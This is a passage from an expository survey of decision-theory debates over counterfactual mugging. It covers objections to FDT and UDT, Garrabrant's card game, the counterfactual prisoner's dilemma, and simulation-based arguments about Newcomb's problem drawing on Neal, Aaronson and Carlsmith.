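Two of Schwarz's other objections concern how FDT works. An FDT agent supposes that a mathematical function returns an output that it does not in fact return. In ordinary mathematics everything follows from a falsehood, so one could derive from this supposition both that the blackmailer would stay away and that he would not. Schwarz suggests supposing only that one is the kind of agent who performs a certain act, which is not a mathematical falsehood. This change would not weaken the case for paying Omega.

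In the other objection, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he is sure would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably never have been born, and he would rather exist in misery than not exist. If he follows FDT, he therefore has children. A CDT agent in his position takes his own existence as settled, so he has no children and lives a better life. A defender of FDT could reply that this comparison leaves out the CDT agents who do not exist, so the dispute again depends on which agents to count.

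DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, accepts that the deal was good beforehand but denies that this gives an uncommitted agent a reason to pay. The essay is mainly about bets involving self-locating beliefs, but DiGiovanni compares his position with the view that an agent should commit to paying Omega if it has the chance, and should refuse if it is "born into" the problem. Under EDT an agent chooses the best act available to it. Before the toss, that may include committing to pay, which would make it unable to refuse later. An agent that has not committed must still decide after tails, and DiGiovanni sees no reason for it to decide as though the coin had not yet landed, since he says the world in which it landed heads does not exist.

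On this view the agent is consistent, because it faces different options at the two times and picks the best from each set. DiGiovanni also considers people who hold as a basic principle that decisions should be optimal by the prior. He doesn't claim to refute them, but he thinks an argument against updating ought to do more than restate that principle, and the claim that good plans stay rational to carry out is nearly a restatement of it.

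Another suspicion is that payers are fooling themselves, as an agent might be if it takes one box merely because doing so is good news. David Lewis accused EDT of this in 1981, saying that it commended the ostrich as rational. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with the charge but think Newcomb's problem is the wrong evidence for it, because agents can take one box for other reasons. A follower of cohesive decision theory, for example, takes one box because doing so fits a plan it would have made before the prediction.

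Their own evidence is a case in which a fair coin decides whether captors will torture a prisoner named John. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red with probability 0.9 if they are going to torture him and 0.1 if they are not, and otherwise green. After a red light he may pay $1 to make any later light red too, and then the captors erase his memory of the round. If John never pays, a red light means a 0.9 probability of torture. If he always pays, the probability is lower, because the light may be red only because he rigged it. An EDT agent that cares enough about the difference therefore pays, although paying has no effect on the coin.

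A policy selector in John's position would keep its money. Under the prior, the probability of torture is 0.5 whatever John does, and a policy of paying costs him $1.09 on average. Isaacs and Levinstein report that under FDT, John should not pay either, so an agent can pay Omega without adopting the habit that Lewis objected to. An EDT agent that updates refuses to pay Omega after tails because paying brings no good news.

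They also discuss a case that shows how updating can cost such an agent money. Before the agent plays Newcomb's problem, the experimenters offer to keep the contents of the closed box secret for $1. If an EDT agent sees inside the box, it will take both boxes whatever it sees, so the predictor will almost certainly have left the closed box empty. If it doesn't see inside, it will take only the closed box and probably find the million, so it pays the $1. A variant of the mugging gives the same result. Suppose Omega lets the agent answer before the agent learns how the coin fell, and awards the prize by predicting that answer. An EDT agent would agree to pay and could expect $4,950, so it would give up almost that much to avoid learning the result before it answers.

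### The case for paying

Several readers of *Counterfactual Mugging* found it easier to see why they should pay by imagining the other outcome. Suppose the coin has landed heads and Omega tells you that you won't receive $10,000 because you would have refused to pay after tails. You would wish you were the sort of person who pays. One reader argued that, since heads and tails were equally likely, you should want to be that sort of person now, and that if you want to be someone who does X in situation Y, "when Y turns up, you'd better bloody well do X."

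Regret of this kind does not by itself justify paying. Another reader reversed the sums, so that Omega asks for $10,000 after tails and would have paid $100 after heads. You would feel the same regret at missing the $100, but a policy of paying would be worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10,000 = −$4,950. It would be a good policy only if the probability of tails were below about 0.01. The reason to be a payer is therefore the policy's expected value before the toss, which the regret only makes more vivid.

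One can also want to be a certain sort of person without having reason to act like one. Schwarz reports the standard view among decision theorists that in some situations one would be better off being irrational. Anyone who defends paying has to explain why the mugging is not one of them.

Yudkowsky tries to close this gap by arguing that an agent expecting such requests would rewrite itself to grant them. A rule that such an agent would discard looks like a poor account of rational choice. Meacham uses a similar test, taken from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, of whether a decision rule recommends itself. A rule passes if, from the agent's present standpoint, acting on it is among the best strategies by the rule's own measure. Meacham applies the test only to agents that expect to update correctly, keep the same values and follow the rule. EDT fails the test in Newcomb's problem with transparent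 boxes. It also fails for an agent that expects the mugging, because EDT beforehand ranks a strategy of paying above one of refusing, but an EDT agent would refuse after seeing tails.

Which rules an agent would keep is now a separate research topic. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski sketches results for expected-utility maximisers under several versions of UDT, aiming to ensure that an AI system would not remove its own safeguards.

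Self-modification cannot by itself justify paying in every case, because an agent has a reason to rewrite itself only if it does not yet know the result. Suppose the coin was tossed long ago, and Omega would have made the sky green if it had landed heads. Everyone has always seen a blue sky, so nobody could ever have gained by becoming a payer in this game. One defender of UDT concluded in 2010 that you should not pay Omega in such a case, but later gave up that conclusion, arguing that if the coin had landed heads, the outcome would still have depended on how someone under a blue sky would have decided, even though no such person would have existed.

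Another defense of payers is that they are keeping an earlier resolution. This defense does not claim that paying is the best choice for someone who has seen tails. People can resolve to get up early and then do it despite wanting to stay in bed. Similarly, an agent might resolve once and for all to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. If it then meets Omega, it can pay while admitting that paying gains it nothing.

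This makes payers easier to understand, and it fits DiGiovanni's view better than it first appears, since he also approves of commitments made in time. But a resolution can only help causally if it comes before the prediction, and Nesov's agent may never have made one. An agent that first hears about commitments after the coin lands tails has no promise to keep. It is also not obvious that a resolution gives as strong a reason to pay as the argument assumes. If the agent is physically unable to break it, there is no decision left to make, and if the agent can break it, one can still ask why it should not.

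Will MacAskill's Bomb case raises the same question with the agent's life at stake. An agent must take one of two boxes. Taking the right box costs $100. The left box is free, but the agent can see that it contains a bomb, which will burn the agent to death if it takes that box. A predictor that errs once in 10²⁴ cases put the bomb there because it predicted that the agent would take the right box. If it had predicted the left box, it would have put no bomb there. A policy of taking the left box saves $100 almost every time, with a 1 in 10²⁴ risk of a horrible death. Judged before the prediction is made, the policy is worth adopting unless the agent would pay more than about $10²⁶ to avoid that death. An agent that follows the policy even after seeing the bomb takes the left box and burns to death. Many people who would pay Omega $100 cannot accept this, although the two choices have the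 same structure.

An agent that is unsure whether to go by the prior still has a practical reason to pay. Let c be its credence that it should go by the prior. If it weights the two ways of valuing the choice by its credence in each, paying is better when c × $4,950 exceeds (1 − c) × $100, which is true for any c above about 0.02. This assumes that dollars can be compared across the two valuations, and it supports paying as a hedge without showing which valuation is correct.

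### Which earlier standpoint counts

Someone who accepts that the agent should act on an earlier plan must still say how much earlier. Suppose the agent might instead meet No-mega, a being that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Paying Omega is then the better policy only if the probability of meeting No-mega is below about 0.33. If that probability is 0.5, but the agent in fact meets Omega and the coin lands tails, whether it should pay depends on the moment from which one evaluates its policy.

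| What the agent takes as known | Policy of paying | Policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Only that it will meet Omega or No-mega | $2,475 | $5,000 |
| That it has met Omega | $4,950 | $0 |
| That it has met Omega and the coin landed tails | −$100 | $0 |

Refusing is the best policy if the agent considers neither its meeting with Omega nor the result of the coin toss. Paying is best if it considers only the meeting, and refusing is best again if it considers both. The usual argument for paying relies on the second case. But if the reason for ignoring the coin is that one should never act on updated probabilities, the agent should ignore the meeting as well.

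Yudkowsky replied in the original discussion that it matters whether No-mega predicts what he would do if he knew about No-mega or what he would do if he did not. In the first case, a policy selector that knows the odds in the table refuses Omega and collects from No-mega whenever No-mega appears. UDT therefore handles the problem correctly by its own standard, but its advice about meeting Omega depends on the probability the agent once assigned to No-mega, a quite different being.

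A third being that rewards people who would pay cancels out No-mega only if the two are about equally likely. Let the prior probabilities of meeting Omega, No-mega and the third being be x, y and z. Paying is the better policy when $4,950 × x exceeds $10,000 × (y − z). If y and z are equal, the agent should pay however small x is. If y exceeds z by more than about half of x, the agent should refuse. Someone who updates on meeting Omega can ignore these small, hard-to-estimate probabilities, but a strict policy selector has to include them.

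It is also unclear whose probabilities they are. Nesov's agent had no opinion about the game before it heard the result, and nobody can form a plan for every situation in advance. Cohesive decision theory does not require the agent to have made a plan, but it does require an initial credence function. Meacham considers three interpretations of this function. It could be the agent's first credences, although he finds it arbitrary to favour these over later ones. It could be ur-priors, the credences the agent ought to have if it had no evidence. Or it could be the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's place.

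Meacham prefers ur-priors to first credences. An ur-prior covers possibilities that no one has yet thought of, which answers the complaint that the agent had never considered the game. However, philosophers disagree about whether there is only one rational ur-prior. If there are several, two agents with the same evidence and values could disagree about whether to pay Omega without either making a mistake. Meacham also offers a version for agents that are unsure of their own initial credences. Such an agent averages over what it now thinks they might have been, so its present opinions affect which past standpoint it uses.

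A comment on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* raises the same difficulty about a single life. Suppose you are unsure whether to stop updating, and you resolve that if you ever decide to, you will use the probabilities you have today rather than the ones you have then. When the day comes, you might reflect that you would have made the same resolution at 15 if you had known about UDT. It is then hard to say why the probabilities you had when you made the resolution should take priority over those you had at 15, or why those should take priority over the ones you had as a younger child.

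An agent's prior can also lead it to refuse. If someone builds an agent after learning that Omega's coin landed tails, and includes this fact in its prior, the agent can follow UDT exactly and still keep its $100.

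## A card game and a two-sided mugging in which updating costs money

One objection to paying Omega after tails is that the agent gives up $100 for the sake of an outcome that did not occur. Two later cases are meant to weaken this objection. The first replaces Omega with an ordinary opponent in a card game. In the second, an agent that pays ends up richer whichever way the coin lands.

### The card game

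Scott Garrabrant devised the card game, which he and Demski describe in *Embedded Agency*. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars whatever the card is, so she wants p to be as low as possible. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is high. They play only once. Bob cannot see Alice from the other room, but he is good at working out how she reasons.

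Bob does best by being honest. If he really gives a high card probability q, stating p costs him on average

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when p equals q.

Suppose Alice sees that her card is low. If she shows it, Bob states p = 0 and she loses nothing. If she hides it, she loses $0.25 if Bob thinks high and low equally likely, and more if he takes a hidden card as a sign of a high one. An agent that updates on the low card therefore shows it, whether it follows CDT or EDT. But Bob can foresee this, so when such an agent hides a high card, he reasons that it would have shown a low one and states p = 1. The agent then loses a dollar, the same as if it had shown the high card.

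| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Show only a low card | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Show only a high card | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Always show | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |

Alice cannot improve on $0.25 by showing her card some of the time. As long as Bob knows her policy, the probabilities he states average 0.5 whatever that policy is. The average of p² is then 0.25 plus the variance of p, which is zero only if she never shows her card. Before drawing, Alice would therefore want to commit to hiding her card and to let Bob see her commit. An agent following UDT hides a low card without any commitment.

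*Embedded Agency* calls the game equivalent to counterfactual mugging. The low card corresponds to tails, and hiding it corresponds to paying, at a cost of $0.25. The high card corresponds to heads. When Alice draws it, she loses $0.25 instead of $1 if she is someone who would have hidden a low card, so she is $0.75 better off. A policy of hiding is therefore better by 0.5 × $0.75 − 0.5 × $0.25 = $0.25 on average, just as a policy of paying Omega is better by $4,950. The two games have the same structure, but the odds matter less in the card game. If a fraction h of the cards are high, hiding costs h² every time and showing only low cards costs h on average, so hiding is better for any deck with both kinds of card. In the mugging, paying is a bad policy if heads is unlikely enough.

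The card game removes some of the mugging's distractions. Omega's offer can look like a trick, but Bob offers Alice nothing, and the problem arises only because she has something to hide. People who decline to comment only when they have a secret give it away by declining, so they have to decline at other times too. A commenter on Leong's *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* (2020) expected the game to meet fewer objections than the mugging, because good poker players reason this way. The commenter also liked that one can compare Alice's strategies, as in ordinary game theory, without asking how Omega works out what an agent would do in a situation that never arises.

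Leong replied that in a game played once, Alice has no real reason to hide a low card unless Bob is a fairly powerful predictor. Suppose Bob judges whether Alice hides low cards or shows them, is right with probability a in either case, and always trusts his judgement. Hiding then costs her a × $0.25 + (1 − a) × $1 on average, and showing low cards costs 0.5 × [a × $1 + (1 − a) × $0.25]. Hiding is cheaper only if a exceeds 7/9, or about 0.78, whereas Omega needs an accuracy of only 0.505. Few people could read a stranger that well from another room. Poker players also play many hands, so even a causal reasoner has a reason to protect its reputation. Some of the game's appeal may therefore come from repetition, which the rules exclude.

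The original complaint also applies to this game. If Alice holds a low card and hides it, she loses $0.25, and the only Alice who would have gained is one with a high card, who does not exist. But the game does show, in a familiar setting, that information can hurt an agent that updates. If Bob knows that Alice has not looked at her card, he learns nothing when she hides it, and she loses $0.25. If she looks, her expected loss is $0.50. She would therefore pay up to $0.25 to have the card dealt face down and not look at it.

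An updateless agent does not need to avoid looking. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* points out that such an agent lets its acts depend on what it learns whenever its prior favours doing so. It declines to when it would lose more than it gains by doing so, for instance because other agents would exploit it. If someone offered Alice $2 for showing a low card, a policy of showing would gain her 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 on average, so an agent following UDT would show it.

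### The two-sided mugging

In 2019, Chris Leong and a writer known online as Cousin_it independently came up with a case they hoped would answer the complaint more directly. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, Omega tosses a fair coin, tells the agent how it landed, and asks for $100 either way. Omega gives the agent $10,000 if it predicted that the agent would have paid had the coin landed on the other side. Omega makes this prediction before the agent chooses, and its predictions are perfect.

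| Policy | Result after heads | Result after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both sides | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay after heads only | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay after tails only | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Each decision to pay adds $4,950 to the average, as it does in Nesov's original case. Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* describes the prisoner's dilemma as two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. The new case is likewise two counterfactual muggings side by side, one for the agent after heads and one for the agent after tails, though only one of these agents exists, while both prisoners do. Each agent does better by refusing, whatever the other would do, but each does better if both would pay than if both would refuse.

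A UDT agent pays whether the coin lands heads or tails, and ends with $9,900. A CDT agent that sees tails reasons that Omega has already made its prediction about heads, so paying would cost $100 and change nothing. It would reason the same way after heads, so it ends with nothing either way.

An agent that sees tails would do better still, getting $10,000, if it refused to pay now but would have paid after heads. But if it refuses because the coin has already landed and paying can no longer help, it would have refused after heads for the same reason. To collect the $10,000, it would need a policy of paying after heads and refusing after tails, and that policy loses $100 if the coin lands heads.

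In the original mugging, agents that refuse to pay can argue that they are $100 ahead of those that pay, among agents that have seen tails. That argument fails in the two-sided case, where agents that pay on both sides are $9,900 ahead of agents that never pay, whichever side they have seen. Leong concluded that it is a mistake to consider only the branch one is in.

### Whether the payer is helping anyone else

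Other readers thought the case supported a weaker conclusion, because an agent that sees tails could pay entirely for its own benefit. It knows that Omega has predicted what it would have done after heads, and that it would probably have made the same choice there. Paying is therefore evidence that it is about to receive $10,000 in the actual world. An evidential reasoner thinks the same way in Newcomb's problem, and the reasoning doesn't require the agent to care about a version of itself that saw heads. In Nesov's case, paying doesn't benefit the agent in the actual world, so one can consistently pay in the two-sided case and refuse in his.

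The commenter on Leong's 2020 post made the same point about EDT, which updates on the coin and can still earn $9,900. Let c be the agent's probability that it would have paid after heads, given that it pays after tails, and let d be the same probability given that it refuses after tails. The agent expects c × $10,000 − $100 from paying and d × $10,000 from refusing, so an EDT agent pays if c exceeds d by more than 0.01. With c = 0.9 and d = 0.2, it expects $8,900 from paying and $2,000 from refusing. The commenter added that someone who paid here but not in the original mugging would probably explain that paying is better even in their own branch, which gives them no reason to consider other branches.

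Leong granted that paying in the two-sided case does not commit anyone to paying in the original. He claimed only that the two-sided case refutes a principle many refusers rely on, that an agent should compare only possibilities in which everything it knew before deciding is true. After tails, an agent that follows this principle considers only possibilities in which the coin landed tails, so Leong thought it would refuse and lose $9,900.

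But the principle alone does not imply that an agent should refuse. An EDT agent considers only the tails world but still pays, because it is unsure what Omega predicted in that world. To conclude that the agent should refuse, Leong also had to assume that it treats its choice after tails as independent of the choice it would have made after heads. He defended this by arguing that an agent comparing its options should set aside what it knows about how it decides. An agent that knew it always maximised utility, and took this into account, would have only one option to consider.

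His critic compared the case to a prisoner's dilemma between identical twins, one in a room with green walls and the other in a room with blue walls. The colours give the twins no reason to choose differently, so each should expect the other to match its choice. The side on which a coin lands seems no more relevant than the colour of a wall. Leong came to accept this. An agent can know that it would make the same choice on both sides before it knows what that choice will be, and can conclude that paying will bring it the $10,000. Leong suggested making the sides unequal, so that Omega asks for $200 after tails but still $100 after heads. Choosing consistently would then no longer guarantee the same choice on both sides, and the agent might have to consider whole strategies.

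A $100 difference is unlikely to make an agent choose differently after heads and tails. An agent that will give up $200 for the sake of the prize would almost certainly have given up $100, so paying after tails is still strong evidence of paying after heads. Paying after heads is weaker evidence of paying after tails, but an EDT agent will pay $100 if c exceeds d by just 0.01.

Suppose instead that Omega's two requests are so different that the agent's response to one is no evidence about its response to the other. After tails, an updating agent then has a fixed probability of receiving the $10,000, and paying only makes it $100 poorer. Its payment helps only in the heads outcome, as in Nesov's mugging, so the original complaint applies again, although the agent could pay out of self-interest if the choices were linked. In both versions, the agent can do well in its own situation without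 caring about a counterfactual self.

Unlinking the choices still leaves refusers with one problem. An agent that updates and refuses on both sides still ends with nothing, and one that pays on both still ends with $9,900. The refuser can answer that refusing after tails saved it $100, and that it missed the prize because of what it would have done after heads. This is correct, but by saying so the refuser effectively admits that a different policy would leave it better off however the coin falls.

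Leong thought the only available positions were to ignore the other branch altogether or to judge whole policies. He regarded any exception for cases like this one as an unprincipled fudge. EDT is a counterexample, because it pays here and refuses Nesov's Omega by the same rule. One reader sketched another intermediate position, in which an agent gives reduced weight to branches it has ruled out. In Nesov's case, such an agent would pay as long as it gave the heads branch more than 0.01 times the weight of its own.

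Leong later found the original version less helpful for explaining the idea than he had hoped. In *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, Omega tosses the coin, predicts what the agent would have chosen if it had landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then tells the agent the result and the rules and asks for $1. If the envelope contains a prediction of refusal, Omega does $1 million of damage to the agent. An agent that would refuse whichever way the coin lands is certain to lose $1 million, while an agent that would pay either way loses $1.

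A sceptical reader replied that the other side of the coin does not exist, so it could not cause him to be punished. Another answered that the prediction is already a fact about the actual world, and that it correlates closely with how the agent decides because both come from the same source. This answer is right, but it is also the standard argument for taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and the sealed envelope makes the mugging more like that problem than it was before. A causal reasoner will keep its dollar for the same reason it takes both boxes. The new version also replaces a reward with a threat. One reader pointed out that people who think one should never give in to extortion might therefore refuse, and Leong had to stipulate that nobody would ever learn of the choice and that refusing could not deter Omega.

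### Gains here and gains elsewhere

Demski's earlier *Two Types of Updatelessness* draws a distinction that fits this dispute. In what he calls all-upside cases, deciding from an earlier standpoint makes the agent better off in the situation it is actually in. His example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can work out the prediction. In mixed-upside cases, such as counterfactual mugging, the gains go to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes in. Whether the policy is good then depends on the prior.

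By this test, the card game is a mixed-upside case, because hiding a low card only helps an Alice who drew a high one. Leong classed the two-sided mugging as all-upside, since an agent that always pays gets $9,900 on either side and an agent that never pays gets nothing. That comparison holds whatever the coin's bias, but it leaves out policies that pay on only one side. If h is the probability of heads, refusing after heads and paying after tails is worth h × $10,000 − (1 − h) × $100, which is more than $9,900 when h is above about 0.99. Paying after heads, considered separately from paying after tails, is therefore a gamble on the prior like Nesov's. The case is all-upside for an agent whose two choices go together and mixed-upside for one whose choices are independent, and Leong and his critics disagreed about whether the choices go together.

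Demski thought it would be easy enough to build a decision theory that handles all-upside cases but not mixed-upside ones. He thought it unlikely that any natural theory would handle only the mixed-upside ones. Policy selection handles both. He suggested that an agent might need two separate mechanisms, one that handles all-upside cases perfectly and another that gives weaker guarantees for the rest, where he expected some mess and compromise.

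One reader of his post saw no need for compromise. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. One axiom requires that the merit of an act in one state of the world not depend on what the agent would do in another. Single acts can violate this requirement, but whole strategies satisfy it, so the reader argued that a rational agent in Savage's sense chooses among strategies. In the muggings, this explains why an agent should evaluate policies before the toss. It does not show that an agent that has seen tails should still rank policies by its earlier probabilities.

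Another reader objected, much as Yudkowsky had argued, that agents expecting a counterfactual mugging would rewrite themselves to pay, and so would abandon any theory that handles only all-upside cases. Demski doubted this for agents that are uncertain about mathematics, because he thought it unclear what it would mean for them to fully ignore what they learn later. When he was later asked whether the distinction had led to any progress, he said that he still used it, but that it had not yet helped him solve either part of the problem.

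## When the prediction is made by running a copy of the agent

In the cases so far, an agent that hears Omega's request knows that the coin landed tails. A causal reasoner refuses to pay because it knows this, and most arguments for paying require it to set that knowledge aside. But suppose Omega predicts by running a copy of the agent, and the copy hears the same request after heads. An agent that hears the request then can't be sure how the coin landed. It can update on everything it has learned, choose by causal effects alone, and still pay. This idea comes from discussions of Newcomb's problem, where it gives a causal reasoner a reason to take one box.

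### The simulation argument in Newcomb's problem

In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), Neal wrote that he would find the argument for taking both boxes convincing if he could ignore how the predictor makes such accurate forecasts. Because some people's choices could depend on almost any detail of their memories and inclinations, he concluded that the predictor must measure the agent's brain and simulate its thinking on a very powerful computer. On a functionalist view of consciousness, under which anything that works as a mind does is a mind, the simulation is conscious too. It believes it is standing in front of two boxes and cannot tell that it is not the original.

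If the agent is the simulation, its choice causes the predictor to fill the closed box or leave it empty. Taking one box then gains the original $1,000,000. If the agent is the original, the contents are already fixed and taking one box costs $1,000. An agent that gives each possibility a credence of 0.5, and wants the original to have as much money as possible, values taking one box over taking two at

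0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

This difference does not depend on what the agent expects its other instance to do. In *Can you control the past?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers an agent that is 99% sure that both instances will take one box. One-boxing is then worth $995,005 and two-boxing $495,505, which again differ by $499,500. One-boxing is better at any credence in being the simulation above 1/1001, not only at 0.5.

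The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had published the same idea a few months earlier, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005). He imagines someone who is annoyed with the predictor and chooses by counting the letters in some words from a childhood memory of summer camp. The total is odd, so he takes one box. Aaronson argues that because a person could base the choice on any memory, a reliable predictor must be able to predict everything else about that person too, and so must be running a copy of them. He thought this let him take the million while still believing that the future does not affect the past. Neal reported that he had written a paper on the idea twenty years before and that the journal *Mind* had rejected it.

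### The same argument in the mugging

Suppose Omega tosses its coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the original agent for $100 as usual. If it lands heads, Omega runs a copy of the agent, tells the copy that the coin landed tails, and asks it for $100. If the copy agrees, Omega pays the original agent $10,000.

| Coin | Who hears the request | Effect of agreeing on the original's money |
|---|---|---|
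| Tails | The original | −$100 |
| Heads | The copy | +$10,000 |

Exactly one instance of the agent hears the request, whichever way the coin lands. The request is therefore no evidence about the coin, and the rival rules for forming self-locating beliefs agree that the agent should give a credence of 0.5 to being the copy. For a causal reasoner that cares about the original's money, paying is worth

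0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and refusing is worth nothing. An EDT agent gets the same figures and also pays.

This equals what a policy of paying was worth before the toss. Each term of the policy sum now matches a situation the agent might be in. The match is less exact in Newcomb's problem, where both instances exist in the same world. Neal points out that if both take one box, the original gains $999,000, twice the gain that the causal reasoner calculates from its own choice.

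The match also holds when Omega makes some kinds of mistakes. Suppose the copy always answers as the original would, but Omega records its answer correctly only with probability a. Agreeing then raises the copy's chance of winning the prize for the original from 1 − a to a, so paying is worth 0.5 × (2a − 1) × $10,000 − $50, the same formula that gave the payer's advantage as judged before the toss. Errors in the simulation itself are more troublesome, because an agent might have reason to think that the simulation gets its own line of thought wrong.

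A causal reasoner that pays on these grounds would refuse if it knew that the coin had landed tails, because it has not committed itself in advance and does not value an outcome it has ruled out. The argument works only if Omega really runs a copy, and the copy has the same evidence as the agent and cares about the original's money. None of these conditions is part of Nesov's original case.

### What Omega tells the copy

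To give the copy the same evidence as the original, Omega has to tell it that the coin landed tails when the coin landed heads. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* describes Omega as "absolutely honest and trustworthy". If Omega is also honest with simulated copies, an agent that hears "tails" can infer that it is the original and that the coin did land tails, so a causal reasoner keeps its $100.

In Newcomb's problem, the simulation may also hear something false, that the predictor has already filled the boxes. But the timing of the prediction matters less there, and the predictor could avoid mentioning it. In the mugging, the false statement is about the coin, the one fact the agent is supposed to have learned.

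Omega cannot solve the problem by telling the copy the truth. Carlsmith shows why with Newcomb's problem. If the simulation could read on the wall that it was a simulation, it would take one box. The original, in a room with different writing, would take both and leave with $1,001,000. Likewise, a copy that knew the coin had landed heads would agree to pay, since agreeing would cost the original nothing and win it $10,000. The original would still refuse after tails. Omega would therefore reward an agent that does not pay, so it can predict such an agent by questioning a copy only if it deceives the copy.

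One could say that Omega is honest only with real people. The agent would then have to know that it is real before it could rely on what Omega says about the coin. This rescues the simulation argument, but readers of the original case would naturally assume a broader kind of honesty.

Alternatively, Omega could say to whoever is listening, "Either the coin landed tails, or I am running you to find out what you would do." This is true in both cases and leaves the agent's credence in tails at 0.5, so the agent, unlike in Nesov's case, has not learned that the coin landed tails. Someone who refuses to pay in Nesov's case could happily pay here, just as anyone might pay $100 for an even chance of $10,000.

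One can also argue that Omega deceives no one. In Dai's version of the mugging, Omega only examines how an algorithm responds to the input "tails", which is not the same as lying to someone. However, the simulation argument depends on someone receiving that input and wondering whether they are the original. As the prediction gets closer to a bare calculation, it becomes easier to call Omega honest, but the agent has less reason to think that it might be inside the prediction.

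### Whether the copy cares about the original's money

The copy never receives the $10,000. Suppose the agent cares only about what happens to the instance making the choice, and expects Omega to switch the copy off once it has answered. Paying then makes no difference to the agent if it is the copy and costs it $100 if it is the original. The expected value of paying is therefore 0.5 × $0 − 0.5 × $100 = −$50, so a causal reasoner refuses even though it is unsure how the coin fell.

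Carlsmith makes this objection using Newcomb's problem. Suppose a selfish agent is 99% sure that both instances will take both boxes. One-boxing is worth 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 to the agent and two-boxing is worth 0.5 × $11,000 = $5,500, so it takes both boxes.

In reply to a comment on his post, Aaronson simply assumed that a simulated agent would still want to maximise the real agent's earnings. Neal argues for this assumption. He thinks it would be bizarre for a simulation to have no sympathy for the original, since it has almost the same thoughts and is never sure that it is not the original. He also doubts that complete indifference is coherent. People change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about their present self, and not about people who closely resemble it, would have no reason to care about their future self.

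This argument has some force in the mugging. After heads, the original has all the copy's memories except those of the last few minutes. Someone who expected to forget the last few minutes would still care about having $10,000 afterwards, and the copy is in a similar situation. But a selfish person can reply that their future self will continue their life, while the original will not continue the copy's. Carlsmith considers such selfishness perfectly consistent. He adds that anyone who says the copy ought to care is objecting to the agent's values, which decision theorists usually take as given.

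An agent needs to care only a little about the original to pay. If the copy values each dollar the original receives at k times what it would value a dollar of its own, paying is better when k exceeds 0.01. The agent need not care about the original at all if, as Neal suggested in 2006, it had planned all along to give the money to charity. Both instances then want the charity to have the money, and neither cares which of them receives it first.

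### Predictions made without a copy

Nesov says that Omega can "compute the counterfactual truth" about what the agent would do, but he doesn't say that it runs a copy to do so. If Omega instead studies the agent's reasoning and deduces that it would pay, no instance of the agent hears the request after heads. An agent that hears the request can therefore be certain that the coin landed tails, so a causal reasoner refuses to pay.

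A causal reasoner that is unsure how Omega predicts its choice might still pay. Let d be the probability that after heads Omega would run a copy and tell it "tails", instead of deducing the answer. An agent told "tails" has credence d/(1 + d) that it is the copy, and paying is better if d exceeds 0.01.

| Probability d that Omega runs a copy | Credence in being the copy | Value of paying to a causal reasoner |
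|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | $4,950 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | $3,267 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | $818 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | $0 |
| 0 | 0 | −$100 |

If Omega is equally reliable with either method, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 before the toss in every row. A causal reasoner's choice therefore depends on a detail that doesn't affect how well payers do.

Neal thinks a predictor could be nearly perfect only by simulating the agent. A person's choice may depend on whether they happen to recall an old memory, or whether a pencil breaks during a calculation, and he thinks only a detailed simulation could anticipate such things. He accepts that such a simulation may be impossible in practice. Under quantum physics, an unknown physical state can't be copied exactly without disturbing it, so the simulation of a human could only be approximate. A program on an ordinary computer is much easier to duplicate.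 He also grants that the simulation might not be conscious, in which case an agent that knows it is conscious knows that it is the original.

A less accurate predictor doesn't need a simulation. Neal imagines a town whose residents are descended from Norwegians and Italians, where the predictor is right 80% of the time. It might use church membership lists, library records or bowling scores, but outsiders don't know which. Nothing in this process could be mistaken for the agent, so Neal thinks the agent should take both boxes. He thinks a causal reasoner gets the right answer with either kind of predictor, because it takes one box only when it might be the simulation.

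But a predictor might be extremely accurate about a simple choice without knowing much about the person making it. One commenter on Aaronson's post pointed out that the predictor has to forecast only which box someone will take, not all of their inner feelings. The commenter later added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, a predictor could just check whether a person knew of it and accepted it. The predictor would easily identify anyone who did as a one-boxer, and that person could then do better by taking both boxes.

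Aaronson replied that a person *could* base the choice on any memory they liked. A predictor that had to predict everyone, including people who choose by counting letters, would therefore need to know a great deal, but this doesn't mean it would need to know as much about an agent that always follows a simple rule. A programmer who sees that a long function always ends by returning 42 can predict its output perfectly without running it. An agent that always pays when paying is the best policy according to the prior may be just as easy to predict.

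Aaronson can also defend his claim by appealing to his definition of a copy of you as anything that suffices to predict your behavior, which implies that every reliable predictor contains a copy. But the definition doesn't show that the agent might *be* that copy. The agent can be unsure whether it is the copy only if the copy has experiences or evidence that the agent can't tell apart from its own, and a short proof that the agent will pay may have neither.

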